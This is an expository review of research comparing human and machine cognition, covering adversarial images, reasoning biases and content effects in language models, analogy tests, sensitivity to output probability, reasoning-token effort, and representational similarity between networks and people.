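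Such mistakes look like strong evidence that networks work very differently from people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the invisible alterations exploit real regularities in the world, rather than glitches unrelated to how the network gets other pictures right. They call a feature of an image *useful* if it is correlated with the correct label, and *robust* if it stays correlated even after an attacker makes the most damaging small alteration to each image. Pointed ears are presumably a robust feature of cats, but photographs may also contain faint patterns whose correlation with cats an attacker can easily reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature, because it rewards only accuracy.

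They tested this with a training set that looked mislabelled. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on a whole collection of such pictures and tested it on unaltered ones. The new network labelled 63.3% of pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories, compared with 95.3% after normal training. It should have learned nothing useful if the alterations had only exploited glitches in the old network.

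Another version of the experiment tested whether visible clues to the assigned labels could explain the result. Every picture from a given category received the same wrong label, so a new network that relied on what a person could see would learn to give wrong answers. It still got 43.7% right. This is hard to explain unless the imperceptible patterns carry real information about what is in the picture.

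Ilyas and colleagues think this also explains why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar faint patterns. The same tendency might explain some of the high error consistency among CNNs, although the experiments above don't show this. They also conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the network did. An explanation of the "cat" label that mentioned ears and whiskers would be easy to follow but would leave out part of what produced the label.

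They acknowledge that their experiments do not show that every adversarial image works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of network weights. These bugs reveal little about what networks in general have learned.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, question whether machines' mistakes are so alien. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 meaningless-looking patterns, each with the machine's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone who knew the answer in half the cases and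 tossed a coin in the rest would score about the same.

The random labels might have been too easy to reject. An orange-yellow blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel because of its colour. So another group chose between the machine's top label and its second, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". For 71% of the patterns, people still tended to prefer the top label. When participants could choose among all 48 labels, the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the patterns, against about 10% by chance. Results were similar when the experimenters didn't mention the machine and just asked "What is this?" People also did better than chance with altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading surfaces.

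Zhou and Firestone suggest that the machines' mistakes seem strange partly because of the task. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not express that distinction, which makes a confident "bagel" less bizarre. But the participants had help that a patient or a driver would usually lack, since they knew that the machine's answer was surprising and could see the possible answers. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people could have named most of the objects without some idea of the options.

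The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Zhou and Firestone mostly used visible patterns, while Ilyas and colleagues used alterations that people can hardly see. A well-known example of the second kind is a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after tiny changes to every pixel. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could decipher it, which they attribute to the limits of human eyesight. They may be right, but projection still fails if the network's verdict rests on something a person cannot see, because she cannot reconstruct its reasons by looking at the picture.

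*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people who could recognise the features that networks use would rely on them in their own classifications. Even success at guessing a network's labels would not answer this. A participant who correctly guesses that the machine labels a golden blob "bagel" might never call it a bagel herself. Her correct guess also doesn't show that the network relied on roundness and colour, as she did.

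### What mistakes cannot reveal about procedure

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann treat similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since different steps can lead to the same output, as with the two adding machines. Shared mistakes can also come from the input. If a digit is smudged, both machines may get the sum wrong. Similarly, the kappa between a person and a network may be positive only because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to recognize.

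Their claim that similar mistakes are *necessary* also needs qualifying. Two people may follow the same procedure but slip at random moments, so that their mistakes hardly overlap. Radiologists' half-second impressions, for example, did not fully agree even with their own earlier ones. A low kappa is good evidence of different strategies only if each person or machine is fairly consistent on repeated trials, the two are similarly accurate, and there are enough mistakes to compare.

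The choice of pictures also affects the results, as in the experiment with cropped photographs. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that, on crops found by testing people, recognition dropped by 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machines. On crops found by testing a network, recognition dropped more for the network than for people.

Sorting mistakes by type gives more detail than kappa does. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares models' descriptions of pictures with people's and distinguishes three kinds of error: failing to detect an object, mistaking it for something else, and recognising it but leaving it out of the description. For vision-language models whose designs are secret, the researchers asked follow-up questions, such as whether a person in the picture was holding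 anything. If the model then named the object correctly, they concluded that it had recognised the object but omitted it. However, the question may have directed the model to a part of the picture that had played no role in its first answer. The follow-up answer is also only evidence of behaviour, so it cannot establish what the model had represented when it wrote the original description.

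## Reasoning tasks from psychology given to language models

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", probably because they already know that roses are flowers. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since other things need water too. Replacing "roses" with "dogs" makes the mistake obvious without changing the form of the argument. Psychologists call this a *content effect*, meaning that people reason better or worse depending on how believable the subject matter is, even though believability has no bearing on the logic.

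Content effects are a useful test of language models because a program that mechanically applied the rules of logic wouldn't show any. Shared mistakes are again better evidence of similar reasoning than shared successes. But language models learn from text that people wrote, mistakes included, so they may reproduce the results of human reasoning without going through anything like the same steps. This problem hardly arose with image recognition.

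### Believable conclusions

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave logic problems to people and to several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not repeat answers from their training text. In the easiest problems, the task was to choose the ending of a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The logical answer is "seas are smaller than puddles", even though that is false. People and models usually got these problems right, and the content made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

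Syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion like the argument about roses, were harder. People and models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and three of the models depended more on the logic. The syllogisms that people found hardest also tended to be hard for the models, even compared with others of the same type.

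The remaining problems were versions of the Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. They must pick which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choice is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Many people pick D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break it. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16.

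In this experiment, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance, but only on realistic rules like the one about drinking. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they too did better on realistic rules, though for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant. The models also made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3. The models did this less often, and more often chose an irrelevant card, such as F. Lampinen and colleagues think this may mean that people and models use different processes to answer, though the models' mistakes also depended somewhat on the scoring method.

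Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. The models may have copied mistakes from the human writing they learned from, or people and models may have developed the same habit separately because it is useful to both. Most of what people hear and read is believable, so relying on belief usually leads them to true conclusions, and it also helps a model predict the next words in a text. The resemblance reveals little about how models process an argument if they copied people. If both adapted to the same world, they share something closer to a strategy, though perhaps not the same steps. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, so Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing what models learn from and seeing whether the effect disappears. They also point out that people pick up habits of reasoning from one another, so even copying would be somewhat like how people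 acquire them.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that later researchers found content effects in other forms of logical argument, but that the mechanisms behind these effects remain poorly understood. Making a model write out its reasoning does not reliably reduce them. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to reason step by step and to ignore whether the statements were plausible. The models often wrote logical-looking steps that led to the same biased verdict, for example by treating the fact that birds aren't cows as if it settled whether an argument about them was valid. However, they had room for only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so this result may not apply to models trained to reason at much greater length.

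Engineers now treat the content effect as a defect to remove. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest that scores systems on syllogisms with the formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If believability does not affect a system's verdicts, its content effect is 0 and its score equals its accuracy. A content effect of 1 on the contest's scale lowers the score by about 41%. A system that did well in the contest would be better at logic than most people, and so would reason less like them.

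### Answers that come to mind first

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to find out whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Most people think first of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

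These questions are famous, and a model may have seen the answers, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski prepared 150 new ones for *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave them to several generations of OpenAI's models and to about 450 people. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to say when the cave was half full. The correct answer is day 59, but day 30 is tempting.

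| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave answers that were wrong in other ways or made no sense. Human-like mistakes appeared as models became able to understand the questions, grew more common than in people, and then disappeared. Someone who had tested only GPT-3 might have concluded that language models share human intuitions, which would have been out of date with the next release.

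Part of the improvement came from written working, which appeared in nearly all of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and most of ChatGPT-4's. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, it gave the tempting answer only 29% of the time. Its correct answers rose to 28%, but its other mistakes also rose, to 43%, because much of the algebra was bad. When the instructions forbade any explanation, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right, although its rate of tempting answers rose to 10%. Solved examples also helped GPT-3. On questions like "If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets?", two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%. But anyone can answer those questions correctly by repeating the length of time in the question, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had understood them.

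*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), a companion manuscript, gives the best evidence that the same features of a question mislead people and models. Hagendorff and Fabi reworded the questions to remove the misleading phrases. GPT-3 got every bat-and-ball question right without the phrase "more than", and 98% of the questions about growth right without "doubles" or "triples". GPT-3 could evidently do the arithmetic, and particular phrases caused the mistake, as psychologists believe they do in people.

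For another type of mistake, they suggest an explanation that doesn't involve an intuition shared with people. When asked where on their bodies whales have their gills, GPT-3 answered that they are on the sides of the head, though separate questions showed that it had the knowledge needed to spot the error in the question. In writing, people seldom reply to a question by challenging it, so the training text probably contains few such replies. The model may therefore be continuing the text in the most usual way, whereas a person who misses the error may have read too quickly.

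How far this applies to current models depends on the test. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the mistakes earlier studies found on classic tests. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were mostly less prone to cognitive biases than people, though people did better at logical reasoning.

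*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were no less biased than similar models without that training. It compared pairs of models from four families on 30 short scenarios that tested for six biases, including anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it, and escalation of commitment, where people keep backing a failing plan. The reasoning models were slightly more biased in every family, but the overall difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.157). Puzzles like the bat and the ball have an answer that a model can calculate, and calculating it avoids the error. Extra reasoning may help less with judgements that can't be calculated, which would explain why these findings differ from those on the puzzles.

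### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, because they see that the last letter has moved forward one place in the alphabet. Solving such a problem requires finding a relation in one case and applying it to another, an ability many psychologists regard as central to human intelligence.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on letter problems like this and on a new task called Digit Matrices. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows one or more rules, with the bottom-right cell empty. GPT-3 did better on average than students at the University of California, Los Angeles on both tasks, though the best student got every matrix right.

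GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students, such as matrices that combined several different rules. Across types of problem, the correlation between its accuracy and theirs was 0.39 for the matrices and 0.70 for the letters, where 1 would be a perfect match. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign of a human-like process. GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers to the matrices, because the researchers had invented them. But a problem with more rules is harder for almost any method, so the correlations are weaker evidence of a shared procedure than they may appear.

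Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on its familiarity with the alphabet. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West gave people and GPT-3 similar problems with the alphabet in a made-up order. Someone who understands the idea of "the next letter" should be able to use a new alphabet if it is printed above the problem.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this test to 259 people and three GPT models. They moved between two and twenty letters to new positions in the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did worse, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% of these problems right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. On the most complex problems, people and models did badly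 with every alphabet, so we can learn little from those problems about how the two differ.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that made-up alphabets test counting as well as analogy, since a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new order, and language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to find the letters' positions, it was as accurate as people, but it did significantly worse without code.

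Firestone recommends this kind of test for separating performance from competence. GPT-4's mistakes also resembled people's in one respect, as 46% of its wrong answers followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues concede that writing code to count letters "is not a human-like solution". They claim only that GPT-4 could do the analogical part of the task.

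Counting probably doesn't explain everything. Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in a made-up alphabet, which is most of what a simple problem about the next letter requires. Their later experiments also found a failure that has little to do with counting. When they moved the empty cell in the Digit Matrices from the bottom right to a random position, people's accuracy went from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could still say correctly where the empty cell was, and replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its accuracy. Its success seemed to depend on the answer coming at the end. That may be because an empty cell at the end turns the puzzle into a text to continue, and language models learn to continue text.

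Neither side tested models trained to reason at length. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested at least four such models, and all of them scored between 83% and 91% on analogies. These scores suggest that such models now have little trouble with analogies in a familiar format, but they don't show how the models would do with a new alphabet or a matrix whose blank has been moved. We would expect a person who solved ten ordinary matrices to solve one with the blank in the middle, but that expectation would have been wrong for GPT-4.

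### How likely the answer is

The moved blank illustrates a more general idea about where to expect language models to fail. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, recommend starting from the task the models were trained on, which is predicting the next word of internet text. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones.) Biologists reason about animals in the same way. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than a related bird that depends less on stored seeds. Similarly, a language model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

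One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Moving each letter back by the same number of places decodes the message, whatever it says. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% of sentences that researchers had made improbable by replacing some words and shuffling the order.

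The mistakes suggest why. When the hidden sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In another sentence it turned "otters" into "others". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a message given the coded text is proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

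The first quantity on the right measures how well the message fits the code, and the second how likely the message is in general. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, only one message fits, so the second quantity makes no difference. But for a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, several messages remain possible. Suppose "owl" fits the coded letters ten times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times more likely at that point in the sentence. Then "own" is a hundred times more probable overall, and the model gets the answer wrong. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should look as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

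Performance also depends on how common the task is. GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide puzzle solutions, than with a shift of 2, which is just as simple but rare. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse. It sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% of the time in descending order, and texts mention these two orders about equally often. Sorting backwards is therefore unlikely to be harder in itself.

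These results are more direct evidence against a shared procedure than the content effects are for one. If a person decodes one message correctly, an observer can reasonably assume that she knows the rule and can decode the next. With GPT-4, the observer would also need to know whether the next message was a likely sentence. Training on human text seems to have caused this difference, and it might also have caused the resemblance seen in the content effects. Believable conclusions are also more probable text, so some of what looks like human belief bias in the models may be the same sensitivity to probability.

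The models may still be reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people also reason more accurately about familiar situations, and they object to critics who treat sensitivity to content as proof that a model isn't reasoning at all. People also misread unexpected words, so the difference between people and models may be one of degree, at least when a person decodes quickly by eye. It is harder to see why an odd sentence would matter much to someone decoding it letter by letter on paper.

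Reasoning models offer a way to check this, since they do something like working on paper. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. (One of the paper's authors had since joined OpenAI.) On rare tasks, o1 did far better than earlier models. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words about as accurately as from the first letters. But its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable.

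For some tasks the difference reappeared only when the researchers made them harder. On ordinary lists, o1 sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse order, but when every word began with *i*, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. So a model that scores near 100% on an easy test may still have the weakness.

McCoy and colleagues consider whether probability might affect each word as the model writes its chain of thought, or the choice between different lines of reasoning. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), studied the steps models wrote when solving shift ciphers. These ciphers let them vary difficulty and familiarity separately, since a shift of 13 takes more steps than a shift of 2 but is much more common. They found effects of probability and memorisation, but also what they call "hallmarks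 of true reasoning". On this evidence, the models were partly following the procedure and partly guessing at likely text.

The version of o1 in these tests dates from September 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it. Their accuracy on simple ciphers may well be close to perfect. Testing whether they are still sensitive to how likely the answer is would require ciphers hard enough to cause mistakes, and a comparison of accuracy on likely and unlikely answers.

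### Models built to imitate people

In the experiments described so far, any resemblance to people was a by-product of training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) aimed for that resemblance directly in *Centaur*, later published in *Nature*. They trained a language model on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, and presented the result as a general model of human cognition.

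*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that the evidence consists mostly of matching outputs. A system that thinks and one that doesn't could do equally well on such a comparison, which is the point of Block's imaginary machine that looks up its replies. The paper adds that Centaur's supporters assume, without argument, that behaving alike is enough. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur includes no mechanism for how people make choices. It also argues that the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including data unrelated to people. Neither criticism shows that Centaur's predictions are wrong.

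Suppose a gambler leaves a slot machine after three losses because she has concluded that it pays badly. A model trained on thousands of gamblers might predict this only because people usually leave after three losses. If the casino announces that the three losses were a display error, she has a reason to stay. A model that had learned only the usual pattern would still predict that she leaves, but one that represented her reason would not. Passing tests that change people's reasons while keeping the surface pattern would be better evidence that a model shares their reasoning procedure than more accurate predictions on the kinds of experiment used in training.

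Centaur was trained on human behaviour to make it resemble people, so that training is the obvious explanation for any resemblance. Centaur may still be useful for predicting what people will choose, but that doesn't mean a person could predict Centaur by imagining herself in its place.

A cheaper way to imitate people is to prompt an existing model to answer as a particular person, which researchers call making a digital twin. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested several models in this role. Their overall accuracy across 17 tasks varied little, from 67.8% to 72.0%. But the number of biases they reproduced, out of 16 that appeared in the human data, ranged from 5 to 11 (for DeepSeek V4-Flash).

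In one task, the best strategy was always to bet on the likelier outcome. If a light is red 70% of the time, one should guess red every time. Every model did this, but only 30% of people did. Many people in such experiments instead spread their guesses in proportion to the odds. People also tend to persist with something because they have already paid for it, which is called the sunk cost effect. Every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash showed the reverse effect. So training on human text doesn't guarantee human-like mistakes, even when a model is asked for a human-like answer. This weakens the idea that models copy whatever errors people make, though later training to give correct answers may have hidden the errors they copied.

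### Response times and the length of reasoning

Response times can distinguish procedures that give the same answers, as the two adding machines show. Lampinen and colleagues looked for a similar signal in language models, which assign a probability to each possible answer. They measured a model's confidence by the gap in probability between its top two answers. People answered faster on the problems where the models were more confident, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the answer was right. This held for the puddles-and-seas problems and the syllogisms, but not for the Wason task.

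Reasoning models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can count the tokens in the chain of thought. In 2025 de Varda and colleagues compared these counts with the time people took over the same problems, and concluded that thinking takes similar effort in people and large reasoning models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) lists several published responses. One critic denies, in the title of a response, that the finding gives any deep insight into how human and machine reasoning correspond. Those who replied in print maintain that the match is real and needs explaining, and that a chain of thought can measure effort even if it isn't a faithful record of the reasoning.

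Long questions take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more, so length alone could explain a link between response times and token counts. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Problem length correlated strongly with people's response times, at 0.67. The researchers therefore predicted people's response times and each model's token counts from length alone, then compared how far the actual values differed from those predictions. Problems that took people longer than predicted also took models more tokens than predicted. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this relation was very unlikely to be due to chance. Including wrong answers made no significant difference.

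*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* varied how much reasoning two GPT-OSS models were allowed to do, and the match with human effort stayed about the same. The title suggests one interpretation, that the setting limits how long a model may reason but doesn't determine how long it reasons on a given problem. The paper tested only one family of models, and it acknowledges that the number of tokens is a crude measure of effort because the amount of computation per token may vary.

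The match may come from the problems themselves. Both adding machines take longer on 380 than on 38, so their times would correlate even though they follow different procedures. Training on human text could also contribute, because worked solutions are probably longer for harder problems. A model could learn to write more about hard problems without needing the extra lines for the reasons that people do.

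To show that people and models take similar steps, researchers would need problems on which different procedures take different amounts of time. Shift ciphers might provide some. Decoding two sentences letter by letter takes the same number of steps if they have the same length and shift, but o1 tended to use more tokens when the decoded sentence was improbable. If people working on paper took equally long to decode probable and improbable sentences, the sentence's probability would affect the length of o1's reasoning but have little effect on human effort.

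## Whether networks form the concepts that people use

Mistakes and response times are only indirect evidence of the concepts behind a judgement. Researchers can get more direct evidence from a network, because they can record what every unit does while the network processes a picture or a sentence. But the units aren't labelled, so the recordings are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore usually start by asking which things a system treats as alike. Someone who thinks of whales as mammals will group them with dogs, while someone who thinks of them as sea creatures will group them with sharks.

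### From pictures to distances

When a network processes a picture, each unit in a layer produces a number. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the layer's representation of the picture. Suppose a layer has two units and turns a picture of a lizard into (0, 0), a fern into (3, 0) and a cat into (0, 4). If we plot these as points on a map, the distance from the lizard to the fern is 3, from the lizard to the cat is 4, and from the fern to the cat is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

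A second network has three units and represents the lizard as (10, 0, 2), the fern as (10, 3, 2) and the cat as (6, 0, 2). Its lists are longer, so we can't compare them with the first network's number by number. But we can compare the distances, which turn out to be the same. Now suppose a person thinks the lizard is more like the cat, because both are animals:

| Pair | First network | Second network | Person |
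|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and fern | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Lizard and cat | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fern and cat | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Researchers measure how alike two systems are by calculating the correlation between their columns, which is 1 between the two networks and 0.5 between either network and the person. Neuroscientists developed this method, representational similarity analysis, to compare patterns of brain activity. Real studies use hundreds or thousands of items, since a correlation across three pairs means very little. Even in this small example, though, 0.5 seems fairly high when the person and the networks disagree about whether a lizard belongs with cats or with ferns.

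### The odd one out

Researchers can't read a person's mental representations directly as numbers, so they infer them from the person's choices. In the odd-one-out task, participants see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. Given the lizard, the fern and the cat, most people would probably pick the fern, whereas the cat is the odd one out for both networks in the example.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared how people and VGG-16, an image network trained on ImageNet, pick the odd one out of three pictures. They used 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects and 20 million choices from the network. For the network, they found the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as the odd one out. They then looked for a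 small set of dimensions that would predict the choices. Each object has a weight of zero or more on each dimension, so a lime might have high weights on "food", "green" and "round". They needed 68 dimensions to predict people's choices and 70 to predict the network's.

Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, such as animals or food. More of the network's dimensions concerned how things look, or mixed the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, though the tendency was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text.

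The overall correlation between people and VGG-16 was 0.55, and the best-matched dimensions reached 0.80. But even dimensions that seemed to match differed in content. One of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", yet it gave very low weights to some animals and high weights to cages and mesh. A "string" dimension included thin, curvy objects that weren't string. Standard tools for interpreting networks, such as heatmaps of the important parts of a picture, had seemed to confirm the labels. The mismatches appeared only when Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions directly with people's.

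They also removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions. For example, given a hammer, a lime and a lettuce, both might pick the hammer as the odd one out, the person because the lime and lettuce are food and the network because they are green. Someone who assumed the network shared her reasons would predict its choice correctly but be wrong about why it made it.

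Researchers infer the human dimensions from behaviour, and requiring them to be few and never negative affects what they look like. People may also think more about meaning when they judge similarity than when they recognise an object. Mahner and colleagues accept that human recognition might rely heavily on appearance too.

### How a high score can hide different features

A similarity score can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test pictures. Suppose the test contains only furry animals and smooth objects. A network that responds to fur and a person who thinks "animal" would sort the pictures identically, and the correlation could be perfect. Adding a lizard and a fur coat would lower it. The skin cancer classifier had the same problem because surgical ink and melanoma often appeared together in its training pictures.

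*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose one of the classifier's internal states becomes active for both melanomas and harmless moles marked with ink. The state might represent melanoma and sometimes activate in error, or it might correctly represent "melanoma or ink". Both interpretations fit the same correlations, so measuring how two systems' representations vary together can't show which is right. The paper recommends studying how a system uses a representation in particular tasks, which resembles Chalmers's requirement that a state have a use as well as carry information.

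### Training networks towards human judgements

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on how well its representations of pictures matched human similarity judgements. The training pictures and the task mattered much more. Networks represented some concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects.

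In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the mismatch. They suspected that networks capture close relationships, such as those between breeds of dog, but miss broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals. They first adjusted an existing network's representations to fit people's choices of the odd one out among three images. The adjusted network matched 61.7% of people's choices on new examples. Because people disagree with each other, no predictor could match more than about 67%. The researchers then used the adjusted network to label many new sets of three images, and trained other networks to reproduce the labels.

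To test the result, they collected new human judgements at several levels. On broad comparisons between very different things, the original networks agreed with the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After training, the networks agreed with it 66% to 69% of the time, which was more often than individual people agreed with one another (62%). The networks also became less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. Before training, one network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but afterwards it placed them near other animals.

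The trained networks generally did better at other tasks too, such as learning a category from a single picture. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong but people don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This suggests that the human arrangement is useful in itself, and that ordinary networks lack it because of how they are trained, just as training led the mammogram networks to use fine detail. The method needs some human judgements to start from, which Muttenthaler and colleagues took from a small existing dataset about everyday objects. Using it on mammograms would presumably require similar judgements from radiologists.

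### Whether capable learners converge

Some researchers expect capable learners to arrive at shared concepts without special training. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the idea that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. For example, a box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on other things. Any mind that has to make such predictions would benefit from a concept of temperature. Wentworth hypothesizes that people's concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones.

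One reader of Wentworth's post replies that a summary can be useful without being the only useful one. Even people, whose brains are similar, sometimes form very different concepts. Another reader gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, but sometimes it didn't exist. A further objection is that "justice" probably depends on human instincts and history in a way that "tree" doesn't.

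Wentworth accepts that minds with different needs will use different concepts, so people on a tropical island might have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural concepts have no near-duplicates, so two minds that both have an intuitive concept of snow should mean the same thing by it. VGG-16's "animal" dimension, which was close to the human one but included cages, looks like a counterexample. Wentworth could answer that the network had never learned the natural concept.

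Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar claim about neural networks. They argue that networks trained on different material, such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument based on how often things occur together:

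PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things appear together than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose beaches appear in 10% of scenes, umbrellas in 10%, and both in 4%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1%, so the ratio is 4. Photographs and written descriptions of the same scenes would give the same ratio. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a network trained to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't will arrange them according to this quantity. It should therefore learn the same arrangement from either source.

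The proof assumes that each photograph or description captures everything about the event, which real ones don't. Huh and colleagues point out that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to imagine a picture expressing a belief in free speech.

Huh and colleagues tested the claim on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement or large differences.

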